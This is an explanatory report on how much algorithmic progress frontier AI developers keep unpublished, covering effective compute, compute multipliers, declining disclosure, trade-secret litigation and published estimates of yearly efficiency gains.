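# Unpublished Algorithmic Progress at Frontier AI Developers

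## What unpublished algorithmic progress is and why its size matters

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in training methods or data that lets a model reach a given performance with less computation. Developers can get a better language model through algorithmic progress or by using more computation. Some of this progress appears in papers or in "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The rest stays inside the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outsiders find it hard to tell how much, because a company that describes its methods helps its rivals. Even summary figures can help them. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and conceded that they give competitors "a clearer picture of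 where we stand".

### Two stages of training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and code, split into short pieces called tokens. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the fourth. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 25% scores 1.39 on that word, and one that gave it 50% scores 0.69. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity,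 and lower is better. Developers usually measure it on held-out text, which the model did not train on.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further. The most important part of this training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful answers or actions, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka writes that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later training lets the model draw on it.

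### What counts as an algorithmic gain

Developers can find savings at every point in this process. They can change the architecture, the layout of the calculations inside the model, as the field did when it replaced recurrent networks with the transformer. They can change the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters. They can improve the data by throwing out poor web pages, paying experts to write examples and adjusting how much code to include. They can also change the training recipe, including the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. In reinforcement learning, they choose the tasks, how to grade them and the rule for learning from the grades. One model combines many of these choices. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counted 36 pretraining innovations in two open-weight models,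 Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

Researchers compare such different improvements by how much computation each saves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. This factor is called a compute multiplier, a term that *Compute Multipliers* (2023) traces to interviews with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls the same idea "compute-equivalent gain."

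The Chinchilla result of 2022 is a good example, because it involved no new architecture or chips. DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Ho and colleagues calculated that correcting the ratio cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of frontier models at the time, depending on model size. If DeepMind had not published the finding, the compute saving would have been the same, but nobody outside the company could have looked it up.

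Two borderline cases cause problems later in this report. The first is engineering that makes chips run closer to their full speed. This makes training faster and cheaper, but it is not algorithmic progress as defined here, because training compute is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) and the number of operations stays the same. Developers do not always exclude it. Amodei's description of compute multipliers, for example, includes better ways of running a model on the hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* shows how this can lead to double counting. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their capacity, buys more of them, drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then gets back to 60%. Its engineers have achieved a 1.5x improvement, but anyone who adds that to a tally of the company's growing compute has counted it twice.

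Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, is the other awkward case. The new model can take very little compute for its ability, since the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out that this efficiency is limited. A developer whose best model took 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to match that model with less compute, but not to get a better model from another 10^25 FLOP.

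### Effective compute

The amount of computation and the quality of the methods combine into a single quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute in FLOP, and A is the efficiency of the training methods relative to a fixed reference method with A = 1. Suppose the reference method needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a given performance level, and a developer finds a method with A = 3. A run of 10^25 FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so it reaches the same level with a third of the compute. If the developer instead keeps C at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, effective compute rises to 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model performs as well as one trained with three times as much compute using the reference method.

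A threefold gain in A reduces the loss only modestly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models the loss that training can remove as a constant multiplied by E^(−α), and estimates that under the Chinchilla relation a developer needs roughly 90 times the compute to halve it. That implies an α of about 0.15, so a method with A = 3 lowers the removable loss by only about 16%. Small differences in loss therefore correspond to sizeable differences in compute, with a 5% reduction in removable loss equivalent to about 1.4x the compute.

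Some methods save a different proportion of compute in small runs than in large ones, which a single value of A doesn't capture. A technique might give no gain at 10^20 FLOP, a twofold gain at 10^23 and a fivefold gain at 10^25. For a scale-dependent method like this, A means little without the C at which it holds. Such methods matter especially for secrecy, because an academic testing one on a university's budget could measure no gain, and a rival with fewer chips could have the complete recipe and still benefit less from it.

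A also depends on what "the same performance" means. It can be measured by pretraining loss or by a general capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a score. The method gives each model a capability number, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit published test results. Models can then be compared even if they never took the same tests. The research group Epoch AI maintains a public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Pretraining loss and capability scores can give very different results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

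### The public gap and the lead

People who say that a company has "secret" methods may mean either of two things, and the two can differ widely in size. The public gap is the distance between private and public knowledge:

public gap = A of the best private methods ÷ A of the best published methods

The lead is the distance between one developer and the next:

lead = A of one developer's methods ÷ A of its nearest rival's methods

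A value of 1 means no distance. The table shows some cases for a developer X that has found a 5x improvement, with A = 1 for the best methods published before then.

| Case | X | Nearest rival | Best published | Public gap | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer privately finds the same gain | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5x | 1x |
| X alone holds it | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5x | 5x |
| The rival has found most of it | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5x | 1.25x |
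| X publishes and everyone adopts it | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1x | 1x |

In the first three rows a reader of the public literature is equally ignorant, while the competitive position runs from a tie to a fivefold advantage. Evidence that the public gap is large is therefore no evidence, taken alone, that any company is ahead. The inference does work in the other direction. A competent rival can use at least what is in print, so its A should not fall below the published level, and the lead cannot exceed the public gap. If the public gap turned out to be small, there would be no room for a large lead in methods. (Competence is a real condition here, since a paper rarely contains everything a team needs to reproduce a result at full scale.)

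Algorithmic progress can be shared among companies without being published. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, divide differences in performance into the effects of scale, shared algorithmic progress, developer-specific technology (the "secret sauce") and factors specific to a single model. They capture shared progress with a term for the period in which a model was released. That term includes any gain that all developers have, whether they read about it or each discovered it privately.

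Two developers can be equally efficient but know different methods. Each could reach A = 5 by a different route, and if their methods combined fully, a company that acquired both sets would reach A = 25. A developer with better methods also may not have the better model, because a competitor can compensate with more compute. For example, a developer with A = 5 and 10^25 FLOP has the same effective compute as one with A = 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

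### Sudden or gradual progress

The size of the lead is relevant to a debate that began in 2008 about how AI will advance. The economist Robin Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, expected "a fast, local increase in capability", in a passage that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces. Unpublished methods matter to whether an increase would be local. Forecasters often work in effective compute and let algorithmic efficiency, A, grow smoothly at one rate for everybody. Ho and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, made efficiency depend only on the date, so that two models from the same month get the same A whoever trained them; Ho has since called the assumption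 of equal quality across companies "clearly false". Fogelson and colleagues likewise apply a single growth factor for algorithms to rich and poor developers. If one company privately found a tenfold improvement, a size that Amodei says does turn up every once in a while, a forecast of this type would reflect it only late, as a somewhat higher industry average. By then the company might already have trained a model with it and used the extra effective compute, which according to Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* can mean more copies of a system, faster ones or more intelligent ones.

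Diffusion can shorten a company's lead. Staff change employers, rivals study released products, and teams working on the same problem tend to have the same ideas. If competitors match a tenfold step within a few months, the lead is brief, even though the public gap may stay wide for years. The lead also depends on whether progress comes from one large gain or many small ones. Thirteen separate gains of 1.2x multiply to slightly more than tenfold, but a company that keeps only one of them to itself is 20% ahead, which few people would call a sudden advance. A single company can still accumulate many small gains. If these take thousands of person-years to find, as one school of thought described in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* holds, a rival that missed them all could not reproduce them quickly. These considerations don't determine how fast the field as a whole will move. *Will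 AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes fast progress, which needs only a steep curve, from discontinuous progress, which requires a step or a switch to a new mode of growth. If advances diffuse quickly and widely, the whole industry could progress very fast without any company getting far ahead.

### What outsiders can observe

Nobody outside a company can observe A directly. Outsiders have to estimate E from a model's results and divide it by C, which the company usually doesn't disclose. If a model performs like a reference model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an analyst who guesses that it was trained with 10^25 FLOP will conclude that A is 3. If it was actually trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, A is 6. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Seven kinds of evidence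 are available, and each gives a partial view.

- From documents and testimony, one can learn what developers have stopped publishing and what they say they hold back, though seldom how much compute it saves.
- From published papers and released models, analysts estimate how quickly the compute for a fixed result falls across the field, with the risk, raised by Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that differences in quality they cannot see distort the answer.
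- By experiment, researchers can measure what known techniques are worth at the scales they can afford, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).
- Statistical comparisons of the kind Mertens and colleagues make can detect whether some developers regularly get more performance than others from the same compute.
- Past technical leads give the diffusion lag, the time a rival took to match a method or the public took to learn of it.
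- Internal measurements cover private progress itself, but as a total: Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, and Raschka regrets that OpenAI did not plot the same losses against training compute, which would help to separate A from C.
- Capability trends for single developers, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, extracts by splitting the industry's frontier company by company, can date a change of pace at one developer but cannot identify its cause.

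## What developers have stopped publishing and what they say they withhold

In 2020 an outsider could calculate how much compute OpenAI had used to train its best model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3 and gave both its size, 175 billion parameters, and the length of its training, 300 billion tokens. Training a model of this kind takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so:

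C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

Three years later OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so outsiders had to guess C.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

Brown and colleagues published most of their training recipe. For eight models of different sizes, they listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate, which controls how much each error changes the parameters. They named five sources of text and the weight given to each, with filtered web pages making up 60% of the mixture. To improve the data, they kept pages that resembled good reference text, removed near-duplicates and added curated collections. They also reported that a bug had left some test material in the training data and that retraining to fix it would have cost too much. However, they identified two of the five sources only as "two internet-based books corpora", and OpenAI did not release the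 trained parameters.

DeepMind was about as open over the next two years. It published the paper on Gopher, its largest language model at the time, in December 2021, and the Chinchilla paper in March 2022. DeepMind had trained more than 400 models to find the ratio of model size to training text reported in the Chinchilla paper, and after publication any rival could use that ratio in its next training run.

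| | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion | withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | withheld |
| Sources of text | five, with weights | six, with weights | six, with weights | public and licensed data |
| Chips | Nvidia V100 | Google TPU v3 | Google TPU v3 and v4 | withheld |
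| Training compute | stated | stated | stated | withheld |

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a transformer and that human feedback shaped its behaviour after pretraining. It withheld the architecture's details, the construction of the dataset and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". These two reasons have different implications for the size of OpenAI's lead over its rivals. A company that withholds a method for competitive reasons presumably thinks that some rival lacks it, whereas a company worried about safety might withhold a method that all its rivals already use. OpenAI did not say which reason applied to which item.

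The report does contain one graph about efficiency. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods, fitted a curve to their losses and used it to predict GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, and a, b and c are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small runs. The horizontal axis gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1. This rescaling changes a but leaves b and c alone, which means that a patient reader could estimate from the plot how quickly loss fell as compute grew. The reader still could not tell how much compute OpenAI had used. Nor could anyone compare the curve with another developer's, because OpenAI measured the losses on its own private code. (The loss data that OpenAI released in November 2026 have the same two limitations.)

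### How long outsiders wait

Some developers describe a model long after training it. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 and published the paper a year later. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) mentions six months of iterative alignment, work to make the model respond more safely, so secrecy explains at most part of that seven-month wait.

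More recent intervals between training and release look shorter. Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, so it waited two to five months. Amodei also wrote that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in November and December 2024. DeepSeek published the model and a detailed paper before the end of December.

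These dates give a minimum for the diffusion lag to the public, because a team settles most of its methods before a large training run begins. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as products that outsiders could use and test, but kept the training recipes private.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

The Financial Times reported on 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind now holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often have to persuade several colleagues before they can publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces part of the story, including a current researcher's remark about the 2017 papers behind nearly all of today's language models: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

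The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). People who left a company over its direction, or who lost an argument about their own paper, may describe its rules harshly. Staff would still have first-hand knowledge of a rule about embargoes, but not of the embargoed papers' value.

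DeepMind also withheld papers for reasons other than protecting good methods. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A count of withheld papers would therefore overstate the number of withheld improvements.

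### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Nine questions concern compute, including the amount used in the final training run. Four concern the model, such as its size and architecture, and five concern the properties of the training data. The table shows the percentage of points that seven of the companies earned for their flagship models as of spring 2025.

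| Developer and model | Compute | Model information | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 22% | 75% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 44% | 75% | 20% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Google's 11% score on compute means it earned one point out of nine. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute their final training runs used, and neither trains frontier models. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least about it. About half of the companies described their training stages and what the model learns to do in each, fewer than in earlier editions. Only IBM released code that would let others train its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency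 in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta, once among the more open large developers, released no technical report for Llama 4.

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weaker evidence of declining disclosure than it seems. Wan and colleagues replaced or altered most of the questions between the two editions, leaving only nine unchanged and making several stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74%, so the researchers had to find some of the information themselves. Reversals by individual companies are more convincing. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its flagship model, but gave no figure in 2025.

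A company could also score well on the index by answering every question about compute, chips and cost without revealing a single new technique, so the index does not measure the public gap. The zeros matter for the study of efficiency mostly because outsiders have to guess the value of C.

### What insiders say the secrets are worth

Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 how Anthropic keeps such information secret. He said the company had begun to "limit the number of people who are aware of a given compute multiplier". Very few employees could therefore leak all the multipliers, although more could leak one. He compared this to the way intelligence agencies compartmentalise information, and said some of the secrets are "like a one line equation", which would make them easy to leak.

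A company would probably not go to this trouble for methods it thought its rivals already had. But Amodei gave no figure for the multipliers in that interview, and he was recommending the same precautions to every other developer at the time.

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, "frequently small ones (~1.2x), sometimes medium-sized ones (~2x)", and occasionally one of about 10x. He was more tentative about the overall pace, writing "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year." At that rate, a year's progress equals two medium-sized multipliers or seven to eight small ones, and a single 10x multiplier equals about 20 months of progress.

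If methods improve at the same rate, fourfold a year, DeepMind's six-month embargo keeps its published methods about a factor of two behind its internal ones. A much larger gap between public and private methods would require companies to withhold some methods for longer or never publish them.

The 4x figure probably includes hardware efficiency as well as algorithmic progress. Amodei contrasts it with an estimate of 1.68x a year from his team's 2020 paper and notes that the older estimate leaves out efficiency and hardware. The figure also describes the whole industry, since Amodei credits all the frontier companies with such discoveries and does not claim that Anthropic's are better. The passage is therefore evidence of a large gap between what these companies know and what is public, but it is almost no evidence that any one company leads the others.

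Amodei's argument in the essay also depended on a high rate. DeepSeek had just trained a strong model for a reported $6 million, and Amodei wanted to show that this fit the existing trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nine to twelve months old, Amodei reasoned, so a 4x annual decline in cost predicts an equally good model at a third or a quarter of the price. DeepSeek's model was somewhat worse, which allows another factor of two, so a model that cost about eight times less would be "totally normal". At 1.68x a year, the same calculation predicts a saving of only a little over threefold. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so at that slower rate a $6 million model could have looked like a real advance. The 4x figure may still be right. Amodei had internal measurements that outsiders lacked, but presented the number as a guess.

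Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made larger claims in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that the leading companies had largely stopped publishing their important ideas and guarded them badly, and that stealing the algorithmic secrets of the coming years could be worth as much to a rival as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. Unlike Amodei, Aschenbrenner also made a claim about the lead some developers would have over others. Aschenbrenner argued that companies did roughly the same thing while everyone published, and expected some to progress faster than others once the ideas became proprietary.

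Aschenbrenner derived his range from an assumed rate of progress, not by adding up secrets that OpenAI held in 2024. He put algorithmic gains at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2x, which compounds to 10x over two years and 100x over four. The range is what a country or company would miss if it learned nothing from its rivals, and found none of the same ideas itself, for two to four years. In the essays, he also argued for much stricter security at the laboratories, and he was starting an investment firm focused on advanced AI, so both the policy and the business stood to gain if readers believed that the secrets were valuable.

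Insiders can also have an incentive to understate their advantage. Amodei told the podcast's host that saying much about compute multipliers could help an adversary get around Anthropic's precautions, and an executive with that worry will tend to describe a real advantage vaguely or not at all. Amodei's case in the export-control essay depended on chips being what China lacked, and a large American lead in methods would have weakened it. Since the bias can run in either direction, lowering every figure wouldn't correct the testimony.

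### Silence without a secret

A developer may also publish nothing because it has little new to report. The French company Mistral and the image-generation company Midjourney scored zero on all 34 questions in the index about data, compute, methods and other inputs to training, lower than OpenAI and Anthropic, but few people would infer that Mistral has the best training methods in the industry. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies that invest in computing infrastructure may treat details about compute as a competitive advantage, but they point to a legal motive for withholding details about training data. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A developer facing such a lawsuit has good reason to hide what it trained on even if its data are ordinary.

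Missing safety documents are a separate issue from unpublished methods. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model and its tests, and Fortune (2025) found that the card was still missing in April 2025. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally omit essential facts about the model, such as its architecture, so the card would probably have revealed little about methods.

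### Trade secrets in court

Companies also indicate what they consider secret when they sue. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The complaint pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). Lin wrote that the complaint contained no facts to suggest that OpenAI had induced them to steal anything or that they had used stolen secrets once they arrived, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

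The second version centred on Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer whom xAI had sued separately. Lin dismissed it on 15 June 2026, this time with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the claim again. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to disclose information about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so.

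No court examined whether xAI's secrets were worth anything, because Lin rejected both complaints for what they failed to allege. The litigation shows that xAI considers its source code worth suing over, but not how much compute the code saves. The legal standard may matter more for the size of any lead. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. An engineer who changes employers cannot take files but does take years of experience of what worked and what failed, and a company will struggle to stop that in court.

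Developers still sue over trade secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* (October 2026) attribute the trend to fierce competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI technology. In the best-known dispute open in late 2026, Apple sued OpenAI in July and OpenAI countersued on 27 November, each accusing the other of taking trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI's complaint concerns a new device and its hardware plans. The dispute has little to do with training. xAI is fighting a California law that requires developers to disclose what goes into their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and the state has asked a federal appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure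 Law Helps Consumers*.

### Developers that still publish

Several developers near the frontier still publish detailed recipes. DeepSeek's paper on V3 reports 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token. With these figures, the calculation used for GPT-3 gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The paper also explains how DeepSeek reduced the memory the model needs for long texts, and how it built a very large model from many smaller parts, only a few of which run at a time. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, called these "genuine and impressive innovations".

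Moonshot, another Chinese company, published a similar report on its Kimi K2 model in July 2025. The report described a modified optimiser that kept training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens, and a way of using language models to rephrase good text so that the new model could learn more from it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit organisation in Seattle, publishes the most. It releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with the final parameters, so other researchers can rerun the work or change one step and see the effect. The transparency index covers only companies, so it excludes Ai2.

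The Chinese recipes are less complete than Ai2's. DeepSeek earned one point out of five for data properties because it stated how much data it used, but a team that followed its paper exactly would still have to assemble its own training text. Outsiders also can't verify some of the numbers. Amodei points out that anyone can check the size of DeepSeek's model, since the parameters are public, but not the number of tokens it was trained on.

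If OpenAI and Anthropic had found only the gains that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ai2 describe, the public gap would be close to 1x no matter how little the two companies published. Amodei allowed for some overlap of this kind when he predicted that American companies would soon use DeepSeek's efficiency innovations "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". If US labs had already discovered an innovation, DeepSeek narrowed the public gap by publishing it, but those labs learned nothing new from the paper.

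## Estimates from published papers and released models, and how they err

Outsiders can test DeepSeek's V3, and they have a figure for the compute used to train it. With test results and compute figures for enough models, spread over several years, an analyst can estimate how quickly A, the efficiency of training methods, is rising. The three best-known estimates range from about 3x to about 60x a year. They differ partly because the analysts measured different things, and partly because the companies' secrecy leaves errors that outsiders can't correct.

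### A scaling law with a time trend

The oldest of these estimates, from 2024, covers language models published between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues collected test losses on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of text, from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They knew the loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text for 231 models.

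They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and its data:

L = L₀ + p/N^m + q/D^n

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes. Analysts fit the constants p, q, m and n to the data. Ho and colleagues represent algorithmic progress by treating a model published t years after a reference date as if it had N × e^(gt) parameters and D × e^(ht) tokens. A newer model can then have a lower loss than an older one with the same N and D, and they attribute the difference to better methods. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply, and effective compute grows by a factor of e^(g+h) each year even if physical compute stays the same.

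Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each one by removing models from the data one at a time and predicting the removed model's loss from the rest. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so g + h is about 0.99 and the gain is 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to gains of 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

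This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining. As with later estimates, it is also hard to separate the effect of better design from that of larger size, because newer models tended to have both and the data contain few models of the same size from very different years. The trend implies a compute saving of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe a saving of even 10,000x in their data.

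A smooth trend can also hide large steps. When Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a separate term in the formula, it accounted for a 7.2x saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The interval around that estimate is wide, from 3.3x to 46x.

### A common capability scale

A model's loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether it can write software. In their December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues therefore replaced loss with the capability score behind the ECI, which they fitted to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score S rises with the logarithm of its training compute:

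S = k ln C + b

The slope k measures how much a training recipe gains from extra compute, and b measures how good the recipe is. Effective compute is A × C, so raising b by Δb has the same effect as multiplying A by e^(Δb/k).

The first step is to find k. A company that trains several sizes of model with the same methods and data changes C while b stays fixed, so the slope within such a family gives k directly. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, all from Meta and with four models each. They then subtracted k ln C from the scores of models that had set capability records, which left a value of b for each model, and fitted a line through those values over time. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year:

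e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The answer depends heavily on which models supply k.

| Source of k | k | Rise in b per year | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |

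A small k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute explains less of the rise in scores, better methods must explain more, so b rises faster. Each unit of b also corresponds to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Fitting k to all the models uses much more data but biases the estimate of algorithmic progress downward. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the gains from methods are attributed to compute. The 2.7x in the table applies to models that set capability records. For models with the most efficient methods of their time, the same approach gives 3.5x. A plain regression of scores on compute and release date gives 20x, but it cannot reliably separate the effects of the two because they rose together. Ho and colleagues preferred 6x, which at least comes from model families whose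 methods stayed the same. All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is false for scale-dependent methods.

### The least compute for a fixed capability

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, estimates how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. His estimate does not use k.

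Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For a threshold such as 20 points, Scher selected the first model in the data to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that threshold. Scher repeated this at five-point intervals for models released from 2023 to 2025.

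The estimates varied widely by threshold. At 20 points, eight models released over 28 months showed a saving of 8.6x a year. At 45 points, six models released within seven months showed one of about 30,000x a year. Scher averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using subjective weights, and got 57x, the source of the 60x in the title. Without the 45-point result, the same weights give about 25x. The median threshold gave 16x. Scher expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

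As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, an 11-fold reduction, or about 46-fold a year if the pace held. The comparison is useful because Alibaba published the model sizes and the amounts of training text, so Scher could calculate the compute without guessing at a closed company's methods.

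One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the result. Meta and xAI are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute on these models to make up for inefficient methods. If a wasteful model is the first to reach a threshold, the next competent one will seem like a huge advance. The critic proposed separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

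Scher reran the analysis without the two models, and the weighted figure fell from 57x to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Scher also pointed to the thresholds at 30, 35 and 40 points, where neither model appears and the savings range from about 16x to 26x a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the weighted figure was large for the removal of two models. The critic also maintained that the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. With only the most trustworthy compute estimates, results for individual thresholds ranged from 1.15x to 19,400x. The two still ended up with fairly similar forecasts for the following year, with the critic expecting a saving of about 13x and Scher 20x.

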